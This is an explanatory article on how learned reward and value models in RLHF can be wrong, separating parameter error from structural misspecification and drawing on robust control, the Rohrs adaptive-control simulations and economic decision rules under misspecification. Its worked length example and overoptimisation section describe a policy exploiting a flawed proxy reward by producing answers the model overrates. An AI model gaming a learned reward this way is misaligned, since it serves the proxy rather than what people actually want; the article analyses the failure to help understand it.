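# Separating parameter error from structural misspecification in learned reward and value models

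## What are reward and value models, and in what two ways can they be wrong?

A reward model is a learned function that scores how good an outcome or a response is. Developers usually fit one to human judgements and then train a second system to earn high scores from it. They do this for goals such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, which nobody can define in code the way a programmer can define a win at chess. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward expected from a situation, and some RLHF methods train one as an aid.

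Reward and value models are both estimates, and they can be wrong in two ways. Their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, can be inaccurate because the developers had too little data to set them well, or the model's structure can be wrong, so that no parameter setting would be right. Robust control, the engineering theory of controllers that must work despite model error, has long distinguished two similar kinds of error, but it is much less settled how much this distinction explains about learned rewards.

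### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each a consistent mark out of ten. So a developer typically shows a rater one prompt with two responses and records the choice. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each response a number r and supposes that

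P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will pick each half the time. If A's score is 1 higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

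In current systems r is a neural network. The usual design takes a language model and adds a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r_θ(chosen) − r_θ(rejected)).

A pair in which the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair in which it scores 2 points lower adds 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the formula as a model of a noisy or unreliable judge, who is expected to choose the worse answer occasionally.

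### Optimising a policy against the scores

The system that learns from the reward model is the policy, written π. For a prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible response y. Training raises its expected score but charges it for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, most often the same language model as it stood before this stage:

maximise E[r_θ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses produced by the new policy, π. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often produces responses that the reference policy, π_ref, almost never would. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this type of penalty, although many developers who train reasoning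 models on problems with checkable answers have turned it off.

The best policy under this objective is exactly proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), so any error in the score is exponentiated too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned score into a part that tracks what people would really accept and a spurious part. Both parts tilt the policy through the same exponential. If β is 1 and the reward model overrates one response by 3 points, that response's odds against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of e³, about 20. If β is halved, the factor is about 400. The paper also works through a very small constructed case, where the learned score seems to predict people's choices well in training, yet people accept the policy's outputs less often after RLHF than before it.

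### What a value function adds

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses chess to separate reward from value. The player's reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen earns nothing in itself, yet a position with the queen still on the board usually has a higher value, because it makes a later win more likely. Formally, the value of a situation s under a policy π is

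V_π(s) = the expected sum of rewards from s onwards, if π makes all the choices,

often with later rewards discounted. The subscript matters: when the policy changes, the correct value function changes with it.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text the policy has already written. The reward model scores only the finished response, so the value function estimates that final score at each word or word fragment. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, compares this estimate with what then happens and raises the probability of choices that turn out better than estimated. *Le Critique* (2026) recounts that the value function, or "critic", was typically a second copy of the language model with a single numerical output.

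Many developers dropped the critic after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model without one in 2025. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally performed better when each update used a small batch of responses. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed the versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic, and it matched those that relied on it lightly. Wei and colleagues suggest that a larger batch averages out noise in the update but doesn't reduce the bias from an inaccurate critic.

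### Parameter error and structural misspecification

A policy trained against a learned score optimises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the thing people actually want. With enough optimisation, the true reward often rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert lists several errors that might cause it, including a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences and one that its developers estimated badly, and says it is an open research question which errors produce which failures.

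To tell such errors apart one needs the idea of a hypothesis class: all the functions a model could become by changing its parameters. For a straight line through the origin, the class is every possible slope. For a neural network it is everything that the architecture could compute, with any weights, from the inputs it receives. One member of the class is the best, in the sense that it has the lowest expected loss R on fresh data of the kind used in training. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) uses that best member as a halfway point:

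R(fitted) − R(truth) = [R(fitted) − R(best in class)] + [R(best in class) − R(truth)].

The first bracket measures **parameter error**, the gap between the fitted model and the best member of its class. The second measures **structural misspecification**, the gap between the best member of the class and the truth. More data of the same kind shrinks the first gap but not the second, which only a different class can close. For squared error, the second gap falls when the modeller allows a larger space of functions (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). Statisticians usually call the two terms estimation error and approximation error. *Accurate Uncertainty Estimation and Decomposition in Ensemble Learning* (Liu, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinction between parametric and structural uncertainty.

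The phrase "of the same kind" matters because R is an average over the training data. A misfit can be negligible on that average but very large on inputs the data doesn't cover, and optimising a policy tends to push it toward those inputs.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the true reward of an answer is L − L²/4, where L is its length in hundreds of words. The reward rises to 1 at L = 2 and falls back to zero at L = 4. Raters see only short answers, with lengths spread evenly between L = 0 and L = 1. Each rating is the true reward plus random noise with standard deviation 0.5. The developer fits a straight line through the origin, θL, to predict the reward.

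With unlimited ratings, least squares settles on

θ = E[L · (L − L²/4)] / E[L²] = (1/3 − 1/16) / (1/3) = 0.8125.

The value a misspecified model converges to as data grow is called its pseudo-true parameter. With this value, the line stays within 0.0625 of the truth throughout the training range, and its typical error of about 0.03 is hard to detect under rating noise of 0.5. Outside that range, at L = 4, the line predicts 3.25, while the true value is 0.

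If we refit the model many times on fresh ratings, the slope varies with a standard deviation of about 0.5 / √(n/3), where n is the number of ratings in each fit. The prediction at L = 4 varies four times as much, so its standard deviation is about 0.35 with 100 ratings and 0.035 with 10,000. The error is 3.25 in both cases. A developer who judges reliability by how well refitted models agree, which is the idea behind using an ensemble of reward models, would wrongly conclude that the larger dataset had made the prediction ten times more trustworthy.

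A policy free to write up to 400 words would write 400, because the line gives longer answers a higher reward. Going from L = 1 to L = 2 raises the true reward from 0.75 to 1, but beyond that the true reward falls. At L = 4 it is 0, below the short training answers' average of 0.42. A KL penalty could limit how much the policy lengthens its answers, but it wouldn't correct the line's slope.

The developer's model would still have been wrong if it had been trained on comparisons. If raters had chosen between pairs of short answers, a Bradley–Terry fit of the same line would have had a slope near 0.75. It would have scored an answer with L = 4 about 3 points above an empty one, although the two are equally worthless.

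A better class would help, such as aL + bL², which contains the truth at a = 1 and b = −0.25. Fitting this class removes the structural error but makes the predictions very uncertain, because short answers carry very little information about curvature. At L = 4, the refitted predictions scatter by about 5.8 with 100 ratings and by 0.58 with 10,000. Richer classes commonly have this drawback, but the change is worthwhile here because the scatter is at least visible and shrinks with more ratings.

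### Estimation bias

Developers usually treat a fit this unstable with regularisation, which is any method that keeps a model from following its data too closely, such as penalising large parameters or stopping training early. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of 0.0125 · b² to the average squared error. On average, this halves the fitted curvature. It also roughly halves the scatter and moves the average prediction at L = 4 from 0 to about 1.6.

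| Model | Average prediction at L = 4 (truth: 0) | Spread, 100 ratings | Spread, 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, θL | 3.25 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Curve, aL + bL² | 0 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| Curve with a penalty on b | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.29 |

The penalised curve is wrong for a reason that neither of the earlier definitions quite covers. Its class contains the truth, but the refits still cluster around the wrong value. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this **estimation bias**, a systematic gap between the average fitted model and the best member of the class, caused by finite data and regularisation. Because this bias is part of estimation error, the common habit of calling approximation error "bias" and estimation error "variance" is a little misleading. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the two pairs as similar but not the same. More data may remove estimation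 bias if the developer relaxes the penalty as the data grow, but the bias stays if the penalty keeps its weight.

Jiménez and colleagues think that estimation bias is the main systematic problem in deep learning. Many neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough one can match practically any continuous function, so approximation error should vanish. Reward models do have sources of estimation bias. Lambert notes that developers commonly train them for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and stopping that early is a form of regularisation.

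The argument seems right about networks themselves, but a reward model can still have structural error. Universal approximation applies only to functions of the inputs the network receives, so it does not help when the quality of an answer depends on information missing from those inputs, such as who is asking. It also does not guarantee that the assumptions built around the network are correct, such as the assumption that every choice reflects a single underlying score.

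Flexibility also creates a problem that the toy curve doesn't show. A network that can fit any shape can match every rating between 0 and 1 and still take any value at L = 4. Ratings of short answers, however many there are, can't determine which of those shapes the network learns. That depends on the starting weights, the regularisation and the length of training, so the penalised curve is probably the closest of the three toy models to a real reward model.

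### Noise in the labels

All of these are errors in the model, whereas noise comes from the raters. The same person may rate the same answer differently when shown it twice. In the example, the next rating will differ from the true reward by about 0.5, however many ratings came before it. Noise also contributes to parameter error because it makes the slope vary between refits. With enough data this variation averages out, but individual ratings remain just as noisy.

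Noise in the data and systematic error are easy to confuse in a fitted model. Jiménez and colleagues show that when a model trained on squared error also estimates its own noise level, the estimate equals the true noise plus the square of the model's systematic error. They demonstrated this on an artificial curve that wiggles sharply in one region, where the data are almost free of noise. Regularised networks smoothed over the wiggles, so their noise estimates there were far too high.

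It is easy to make the same mistake with comparison data. If raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the scores 0.41 apart, whatever the reason for the split. Everyone may find the choice close and waver, which is noise. Or 60% of people may firmly want one answer and 40% the other, in which case a single score cannot describe what either group wants, and collecting more votes will only confirm the split.

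## How does robust control distinguish structured from unstructured uncertainty?

Control engineers design controllers for aircraft, motors and chemical reactors using mathematical models that they know to be wrong. They call the system under control the plant. A controller measures the plant's output, compares it with a target and adjusts the plant's input, which changes the next output it measures. This feedback loop can be unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of shrinking, and a controller that is stable on the model may be unstable on the real plant.

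Engineers call the mismatch between model and plant "uncertainty". Scherer, in *Theory of Robust Control*, acknowledges that this is a loose use of the word, since the uncertainty is in our knowledge of the plant. Some of the mismatch comes from numbers that nobody has measured exactly, such as a mass or a spring constant. Some also comes from behaviour that the model omits, often on purpose. *Uncertainty (in) modelling*, a course page on robust control, notes that detailed models take time to build and tend to lead to complicated controllers, which are unpopular in industry.

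### A nominal model and a bound on its error

Most of the theory describes a plant by its response to sine waves. If the plant is linear and stable, a steady sine wave comes out at the same frequency it went in, but with a different height and some delay. The ratio of output height to input height is the gain at that frequency. The delay, written as an angle, is the phase lag, and a lag of 180° turns the wave upside down.

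A transfer function G(s) records all of this in one formula. Substituting s = iω gives the response at a frequency of ω radians per second, as a complex number whose size is the gain and whose angle is the phase. For example, the plant 2/(s+1) doubles very slow signals, but its gain is only about 0.2 at 10 rad/s. Its lag approaches 90° at high frequencies but always stays below it.

The nominal model G is the single model from which the design starts. Robust control surrounds it with a set of other plants that might be the true one:

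H = G + W · Δ, with |Δ(iω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

Here H is a possible plant, and the perturbation Δ can be any stable system whose gain stays below 1. The engineer chooses the weight W, a function that sets how large the error may be at each frequency. Models are usually accurate for slow signals and poor for fast ones, so W usually grows with frequency. Δ may have any phase, so the bound limits the error's size but not its direction.

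*Uncertainty (in) modelling* gives the example of a plant whose gain, time constant and delay each lie between 2 and 3. The nominal model sets the gain and time constant to 2.5 and ignores the delay. The error, as a fraction of the nominal response, is then bounded by the weight W(s) = (4s + 0.2)/(1.6s + 1), which allows an error of 20% for very slow signals, about 100% at 0.25 rad/s and 250% for very fast ones. Once the error can exceed 100%, the real plant might respond in the opposite direction to the model, so a controller should not rely on the model at those frequencies.

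The original description had three unknown numbers, but the new set contains every stable system within the bound, including many that no values of those three numbers could produce. The simple weight also misses a few plants that it should cover, and the engineer has to decide whether that matters.

### The small-gain test

To test whether a controller keeps the loop stable for every plant in the set, the engineer separates Δ from everything else. The nominal plant, the controller and the weight together form a second system, M, which takes Δ's output and feeds the result back to Δ's input. If the gain of M times the gain of Δ is below 1 at every frequency, a signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop, so the loop is stable.

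Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, states that the loop is stable for every Δ of norm below 1 if and only if the largest gain of M, over all frequencies, is at most 1. When several signals run in parallel, M and Δ are matrices, and a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The condition is necessary because, if M has a gain above 1 at some frequency, some Δ with a gain below 1 exactly undoes M there, so the signal comes back unchanged and sustains itself forever.

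Scherer applies the test to the plant 200/((10s+1)(0.05s+1)²) with a controller that stabilizes this nominal model, allowing an error Δ of size up to 1 at every frequency. At 5 rad/s the gain of M is about 1.2, so the loop fails the test, and an error of size 0.84 is enough to start a permanent oscillation at that frequency. But the peak gain of M is below 4, which guarantees stability for every error smaller than 0.25. The test has to cover the worst Δ of a given size, however implausible it is.

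### Why structure matters

Uncertainty is unstructured when the engineer knows only a bound on the overall size of Δ. Often the engineer also knows where the errors lie. In an aircraft, for example, one error may be in the elevator's actuator and another in an engine, and neither error passes signals directly from one component to the other. When these errors are collected in one matrix, Δ is block-diagonal, with each component's error in a block on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

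A 2×2 example shows how much those zeros can matter. Let M have the rows (0, a) and (0, 0), so that its only non-zero entry is a, in the top right corner. M takes signals from the second channel, multiplies them by a and delivers them to the first channel. It has no path in the other direction. The loop can sustain a signal by itself when det(I − MΔ) = 0, where I is the identity matrix, and here

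det(I − MΔ) = 1 − a · Δ₂₁.

The entry Δ₂₁ passes signals from the first channel to the second, providing the return path that M lacks. If Δ may be any matrix, setting Δ₂₁ = 1/a and everything else to zero makes the determinant zero. With a = 1,000, an error of one thousandth destabilises the loop, so the small-gain test is right not to guarantee stability for larger errors. But if Δ must be diagonal, Δ₂₁ is zero and the determinant is always 1, so no diagonal error, however large, destabilises the loop.

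Doyle's structured singular value, written μ, measures this difference. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, define it by

1/μ(M) = the size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0,

with μ(M) = 0 if no allowed Δ has that effect. In the example, μ is 1,000 when any Δ is allowed and 0 when only diagonal ones are. The stability test then has the same form as before: the loop is stable for every allowed Δ of norm below 1 if and only if μ(M) is at most 1 at every frequency. Doyle also showed that one can treat a performance requirement, such as keeping the tracking error small, as one more block of Δ, so that a single test covers stability and performance together.

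Structure doesn't always help this much. Scherer describes a plant with two actuators whose strengths may differ from their nominal values by fractions δ₁ and δ₂. If only one of them is wrong, the loop stays stable under any increase in strength and any loss short of total failure. If both can be wrong, the loop becomes unstable when one actuator is about 10% too strong and the other 10% too weak. The small-gain test, which ignores the structure, gives the same limit of about 10%. In this plant M connects the two channels in both directions, so a diagonal Δ can destabilize the loop at about the same size as a full one.

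Doyle judged that analysis with a single norm bound is "rarely adequate". He wrote that practical problems usually combine uncertain parameters with several separate norm-bounded errors, and that the unstructured test may be arbitrarily pessimistic about them. The structured test is harder to compute, so engineers normally calculate an upper and a lower bound on μ. Doyle reported that in extensive experiments the two bounds had never differed by more than about 15% when all the errors were dynamic. With several uncertain real-valued parameters, however, the upper bound can be far too high.

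The zeros in Δ are assumptions about the plant, and no computation can remove the risk that they are wrong. If a is 1,000 and an overlooked coupling of 0.001 runs from the first channel to the second, the real loop is unstable even though μ is zero.

### Two meanings of "structured"

Control engineers use the word "structured" in two ways that only partly overlap. In adaptive control, where the controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, structured uncertainty means unknown numbers in equations whose form is known. Many engineers call this parametric uncertainty. Hussain (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control*, gives unknown stiffness as an example and counts airframe flexing and actuator dynamics as non-parametric.

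In μ analysis, an error is structured when its place in the system is known. Scherer's general form of the uncertainty Δ has blocks for uncertain parameters and for unmodelled dynamics about which the engineer knows only a bound on the gain. The same error can therefore count as structured under one definition and unstructured under another.

| Error | In adaptive control | In μ analysis |
|---|---|---|
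| Unknown stiffness of a known spring | Structured | Structured |
| Neglected lag in one known actuator | Unstructured | Structured |
| Error anywhere in the plant, with a bound on its size | Unstructured | Unstructured |

Structural misspecification in a learned model corresponds roughly to *unstructured* uncertainty. "Structural" here means that the model has the wrong form, whereas "structured" means that the engineer knows the form or place of the error. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes unmodelled dynamics as the case in which the plant's model lies outside the model set, which is almost exactly what happens when the true function lies outside the hypothesis class. Parameter error is closest to structured uncertainty in the sense used in adaptive control.

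Structured and unstructured uncertainty correspond only roughly to parameter error and structural misspecification, partly because an unstructured set also contains parameter errors. A wrong mass, for example, is one way a plant can differ from its nominal model. More importantly, a control engineer starts with a bound on the error, given by a weight W based on physics or experiments, and can use further measurements to reject a model whose bound is too tight. Economists who borrowed the distinction bound the error statistically instead. A reward model with the wrong form has no bound on its error unless somebody supplies one.

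### The Rohrs example

In the early 1980s, a set of small simulations showed what can happen when a method that handles unknown parameters well is used with a model that has the wrong form. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the goal of adaptive control as controlling uncertain systems in real time through adaptation and learning. Engineers began developing it in the 1950s for fast aircraft, which handle very differently at different speeds and altitudes. By 1980, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers would be stable whatever the values of the system's unknown parameters.

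Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that all these proofs unrealistically assumed the designer knew the plant's relative degree and an upper limit on its number of poles. Poles are the values of s at which the denominator of the plant's transfer function is zero. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, and it determines how steeply the response falls off at high frequencies. Real plants always have fast behaviour that the model omits, so in practice nobody knows the limit or the relative degree.

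In their main example the controller was designed for a first-order plant, one with a single pole. The plant in the simulation was

2/(s+1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor contains the two neglected poles. At 1 rad/s it changes the gain by less than half a percent and adds about 7° of lag, but at 16.1 rad/s it roughly halves the gain and adds about 94°, which brings the plant's total lag to 180°.

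The designer wants the output y to follow a command r in the way that a chosen reference model would, in this case 3/(s+3). The controller sets the plant's input to k_r · r + k_y · y and adjusts the two gains as it goes along. If e is the difference between the measured output and the output of the reference model, the gains change at the rates

dk_r/dt = −r · e and dk_y/dt = −y · e.

Without the neglected poles, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would make the plant match the reference model exactly. The simulations started nearby, at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65. Making k_y more negative can never destabilize the plant the designer assumed, but the simulated plant includes the neglected poles, and its loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

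Rohrs and colleagues ran this system with different commands and with different disturbances added to the measured output. In the last run, they replaced the neglected factor with 100/(s² + 8s + 100), which is slower and less damped.

| Command r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
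| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 2, with the slower neglected poles | 0.1 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |

The failures at 16.1 rad/s come from the phase lag. When the error and the measured signals oscillate at the same frequency, the update rule behaves like an amplifier whose gain at that frequency increases with time. At 16.1 rad/s the lag reverses the sign of the correction, so it adds to the error it should cancel. Once the gain is large enough, the oscillation reinforces itself. In the first run this happened while k_r and k_y were still at values that would have been safe if held fixed. At 8 rad/s the lag is only 133°, and a command at that frequency caused no failure.

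A disturbance at 8 rad/s did cause instability, through a different mechanism called parameter drift. The disturbance adds a sine wave to the measured output y, and therefore to the error e. The update rule multiplies y by e. If their sine waves have amplitudes c and a and differ in phase by φ, the product of the waves averages ½ac · cos φ, which generally isn't zero. The rule keeps adding this average, so k_y moves steadily in one direction. The updates never stop because no gains can remove an error caused by an outside disturbance that the reference model doesn't contain. With a command at 8 rad/s, by contrast, the controller could find gains that made the plant match the reference model.

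The output shows little sign of the coming instability. With a constant command, every pair of gains with k_r = 0.5 − k_y holds the average output at the right level, so (k_r, k_y) can move from (1.5, −1) to (10.5, −10) and beyond while the output shows only a steady ripple. Rohrs and colleagues saw the output appear to settle while k_y drifted for hundreds of seconds, until the loop became unstable. Similarly, the straight line fitted to short answers had small errors on the training data, even though it was badly wrong for long ones.

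Reducing the disturbance only delayed instability. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so halving that remainder quadrupled the time. In the last run, the disturbance was one-fifth as large and the drift was slower, but the neglected poles were also slower, which tightened the limit on k_y to about −4.4, and instability occurred after about the same time.

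In an earlier version of the paper, a technical report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other control methods unless someone fixed this reaction to disturbances. In the journal version two years later, they softened this conclusion and accepted using the algorithms where a backup controller or another safety net could guarantee stability. In the 1983 report, they also thanked two colleagues for finding errors, since corrected, in simulations the group had presented earlier.

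### Åström's explanation

In a commentary printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, accepted the paper's simulations but thought its explanation was incomplete. The paper traced the trouble to operators of infinite gain inside the update rule. Åström thought the main cause was a lack of information in the command signal.

A constant command gives the controller enough information to determine one parameter, but this controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of values therefore fit equally well, and a disturbance could push the parameters along the line of such pairs. A sine wave is enough to determine two parameters, because the plant has to match both its amplitude and its phase. Engineers call such a signal persistently exciting. Åström added that the sine wave must be slow enough to stay within the range where the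 model is accurate, and large enough to outweigh the disturbances. His advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", so if the command doesn't meet these conditions, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

Rohrs and colleagues had already discussed excitation, but more cautiously. They agreed that it could make the nominal system stable enough to withstand some modelling error, but warned that the tolerable error might be extremely small. They also noted that the signals that destabilised their system would count as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure.

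The two accounts seem to describe different causes of the same failure. If the plant had been 2/(s+1), the loop would have stayed stable however far k_y fell, and the drift would have been a nuisance. The neglected poles would hardly have mattered if k_y had stayed near −1. The failure required both a structural error, which made large gains dangerous, and an uninformative signal, which let the gains become large. The proofs of stability for unknown parameters were correct, but they applied to a set of plants that did not include the real one.

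### Repairs

Engineers responded by changing the update rule. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), many of the modifications now used in adaptive control began as attempts to make it robust to unmodelled dynamics and similar complications. The paper discusses this problem alongside how machine learning models generalise to unseen data.

The simplest change is a dead zone, which stops adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. An error that small may come only from a disturbance, in which case the controller can't learn anything useful from it. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) sets the rate of change of every parameter to zero inside the zone. This weakens the guarantee, because the system approaches the edge of the dead zone but the error need not shrink further. The designer also needs some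 idea of how large the disturbances are to choose the threshold.

Leakage, also called σ-modification, adds a term −σθ to the update of each parameter θ, so that parameters drift back towards zero unless the data keep moving them away. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) compares an adaptive controller with and without it. Without leakage, the controller regulated the output very well, but under a persistent disturbance its parameters grew without bound, just as in the Rohrs simulations. Leakage stopped the growth, but *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that the adapted parameters can then no longer be expected to estimate the true ones reliably. The output also settles only within some distance of its target, and that distance depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer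 can't calculate it in advance. Much like the penalty on curvature in the earlier example about answer length, leakage limits how far a poorly determined parameter can drift but introduces estimation bias.

A third repair, projection, keeps the parameters inside fixed limits. The usual rule applies in the interior, but any outward movement slows to a stop near the limit. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, observe that most earlier responses to Rohrs were qualitative or held only locally, and often relied on an exciting command. They prove that, with projection, all signals in the loop remain bounded for any bounded command, provided the neglected dynamics belong to a certain class, which includes the poles in the Rohrs example. For that plant, their main condition requires k_y to stop before −17, the value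 at which the loop with the neglected poles becomes unstable.

Projection works here because the designer supplies information that the adaptive controller can't acquire by adjusting its gains. The designer has to know at least roughly how fast the neglected poles are to know that the limit should be above −17. The limits must also be wide enough to contain the gains that the plant's unknown parameters might require. Hussain calls this a fundamental trade-off between adaptation and robustness, since wider limits on the parameters leave a smaller class of unmodelled dynamics that the controller can tolerate.

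Guarantees of this kind can be too conservative to be useful. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes a general solution from 1988 whose error bounds grew so fast with the parameter uncertainty that it guaranteed only negligible robustness. Hussain's slides include a much tighter guarantee, for an aircraft-like plant with an input delay. An earlier analysis could guarantee stability for delays of up to about 4 milliseconds. A newer analysis raised that limit to 230 milliseconds, close to the delay of about 245 milliseconds at which the simulated loop became unstable.

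Similar results now exist for nonlinear plants, including ones that engineers model with neural networks. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) considers a plant

next output = f(θ, past outputs, inputs) + η + noise,

where θ is unknown and η stands for everything that f cannot represent. The paper bounds η by δ times one plus the size of the past outputs and inputs, so the unmodelled part may grow as the system moves further from rest. It proves that adaptation remains stable as long as δ is below some threshold δ₀.

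If f is a neural network, the network's approximation error becomes part of η. Enlarging the hypothesis class by using a larger network may reduce this structural error. But the larger network's output may also change more sharply when its inputs change, which lowers δ₀, the amount of remaining error that the loop can tolerate. The paper leaves open how δ₀ depends on the network's architecture.

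## Does the distinction carry over to a learned reward?

Control theorists classify model errors by their effect on a feedback loop. A developer training a policy on a reward model instead needs to choose well when every available model of people's preferences may be wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to this kind of choice, and their work is the most developed link between control theory and learned rewards.

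### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, separate three kinds of uncertainty that a decision maker may face. Someone betting on a die known to be fair faces only risk, because the probabilities are known. If the die may be fair or loaded towards six, the bettor also faces ambiguity about which model to use. If somebody might be swapping dice between throws, both models may be misspecified, because neither allows for swapping.

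Hansen and Sargent call the models on the bettor's list "structured", because each has few parameters and a substantive reason behind it. "Unstructured" models are outside the list and only have to be statistically close to a structured one, as measured by KL divergence, which economists call relative entropy. Adaptive control uses "structured" similarly, so structural misspecification again counts as unstructured.

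Ambiguity and misspecification are easy to confuse. Hansen and Sargent developed a robust-control criterion out of concern that a decision maker's models were wrong (misspecification), and other economists later based axioms on it. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent reinterpret those axioms and find that they express doubt about how to weight the models (ambiguity). Their lecture notes of the same title give each doubt its own penalty, so a decision maker can fear one more than the other.

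### A criterion for choosing with wrong models

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule for such choices from axioms. Let Q be the set of structured models, f an option and u(f) the utility of its outcome. The rule gives each option the value

V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) },

and the decision maker picks the option with the highest value. Here p can be any probability model at all, on the list or off it, and E_p[u(f)] is what the option would be worth on average if p were true. The cost c(p, q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, so the inner minimum is the distance from p to the nearest structured model.

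One can picture an opponent who picks p to make the option look as bad as possible but is penalized more the further p is from Q. Without that penalty, the opponent could always assume the worst conceivable outcome. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around the structured ones.

In the most tractable case, the cost is λ · KL(p ‖ q). The number λ expresses how much the decision maker fears misspecification, and a *smaller* λ means more fear, because it makes distant models cheaper for the opponent. The worst p then takes the probabilities in q, multiplies each by exp(−u/λ) and rescales them to add up to 1, which makes bad outcomes more likely. Substituting this back gives

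V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)],

which the decision maker can calculate from the structured models alone. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) arrives at the same log-exponential form for uncertain rewards, with the KL coefficient β in the place of λ. If the cost is a chi-squared distance instead, the value of an option under each q is usually its mean utility minus its variance divided by 2λ.

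Suppose a chatbot can give a familiar answer, which is always worth 0.5, or an unusual one, which is worth 1 if it satisfies the user and 0 if it doesn't. One fitted model estimates a 70% chance that the unusual answer will satisfy the user, and another estimates 60%.

| λ | Value of the unusual answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.60 | Unusual |
| 5 | 0.58 | Unusual |
| 1 | 0.48 | Familiar |

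At λ = 1, the worst p gives the unusual answer a 36% chance of success. The answer's value is 0.36 plus a penalty of 0.12 for the distance between p and the 60% model.

The axioms don't determine λ, which describes the decision maker's attitude, not how wrong the models are. Hansen and Sargent follow the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 suggestion to work out the worst-case beliefs behind a cautious choice and ask whether they are reasonable. In the example, the developer would ask whether 36% is believable when both models give at least 60%.

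The same paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also covers a less cautious decision maker, who averages over Q with prior weights instead of taking the minimum. They read each weight as the probability that a model is the closest in Q to the truth, since it can't be the probability that the model is correct if every model in Q is wrong. The closest model is similar to a pseudo-true parameter, which gives a wrong model its best possible fit.

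### Why the worst case over a list is neutral

When λ is infinite, the opponent can't choose a model outside Q, and the rule becomes max-min, which rates each option by the lowest expected utility that any model in Q assigns to it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that max-min is neutral towards misspecification, despite its apparent caution. A neutral decision maker, in their sense, always follows the models in Q when they all rank the options the same way. Both models in the example rate the unusual answer above 0.5, so a neutral decision maker has to choose it, whereas the rule at λ = 1 rejects it.

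Within their framework, max-min is also the *only* neutral rule. Let m be the lowest expected utility of an option under any model in Q. The option's value can't be above m, because the opponent can use any model in Q without penalty. It also can't be below m, because the option is at least as good as a sure payoff of m under every model in Q, so a neutral decision maker must rate it at least that highly.

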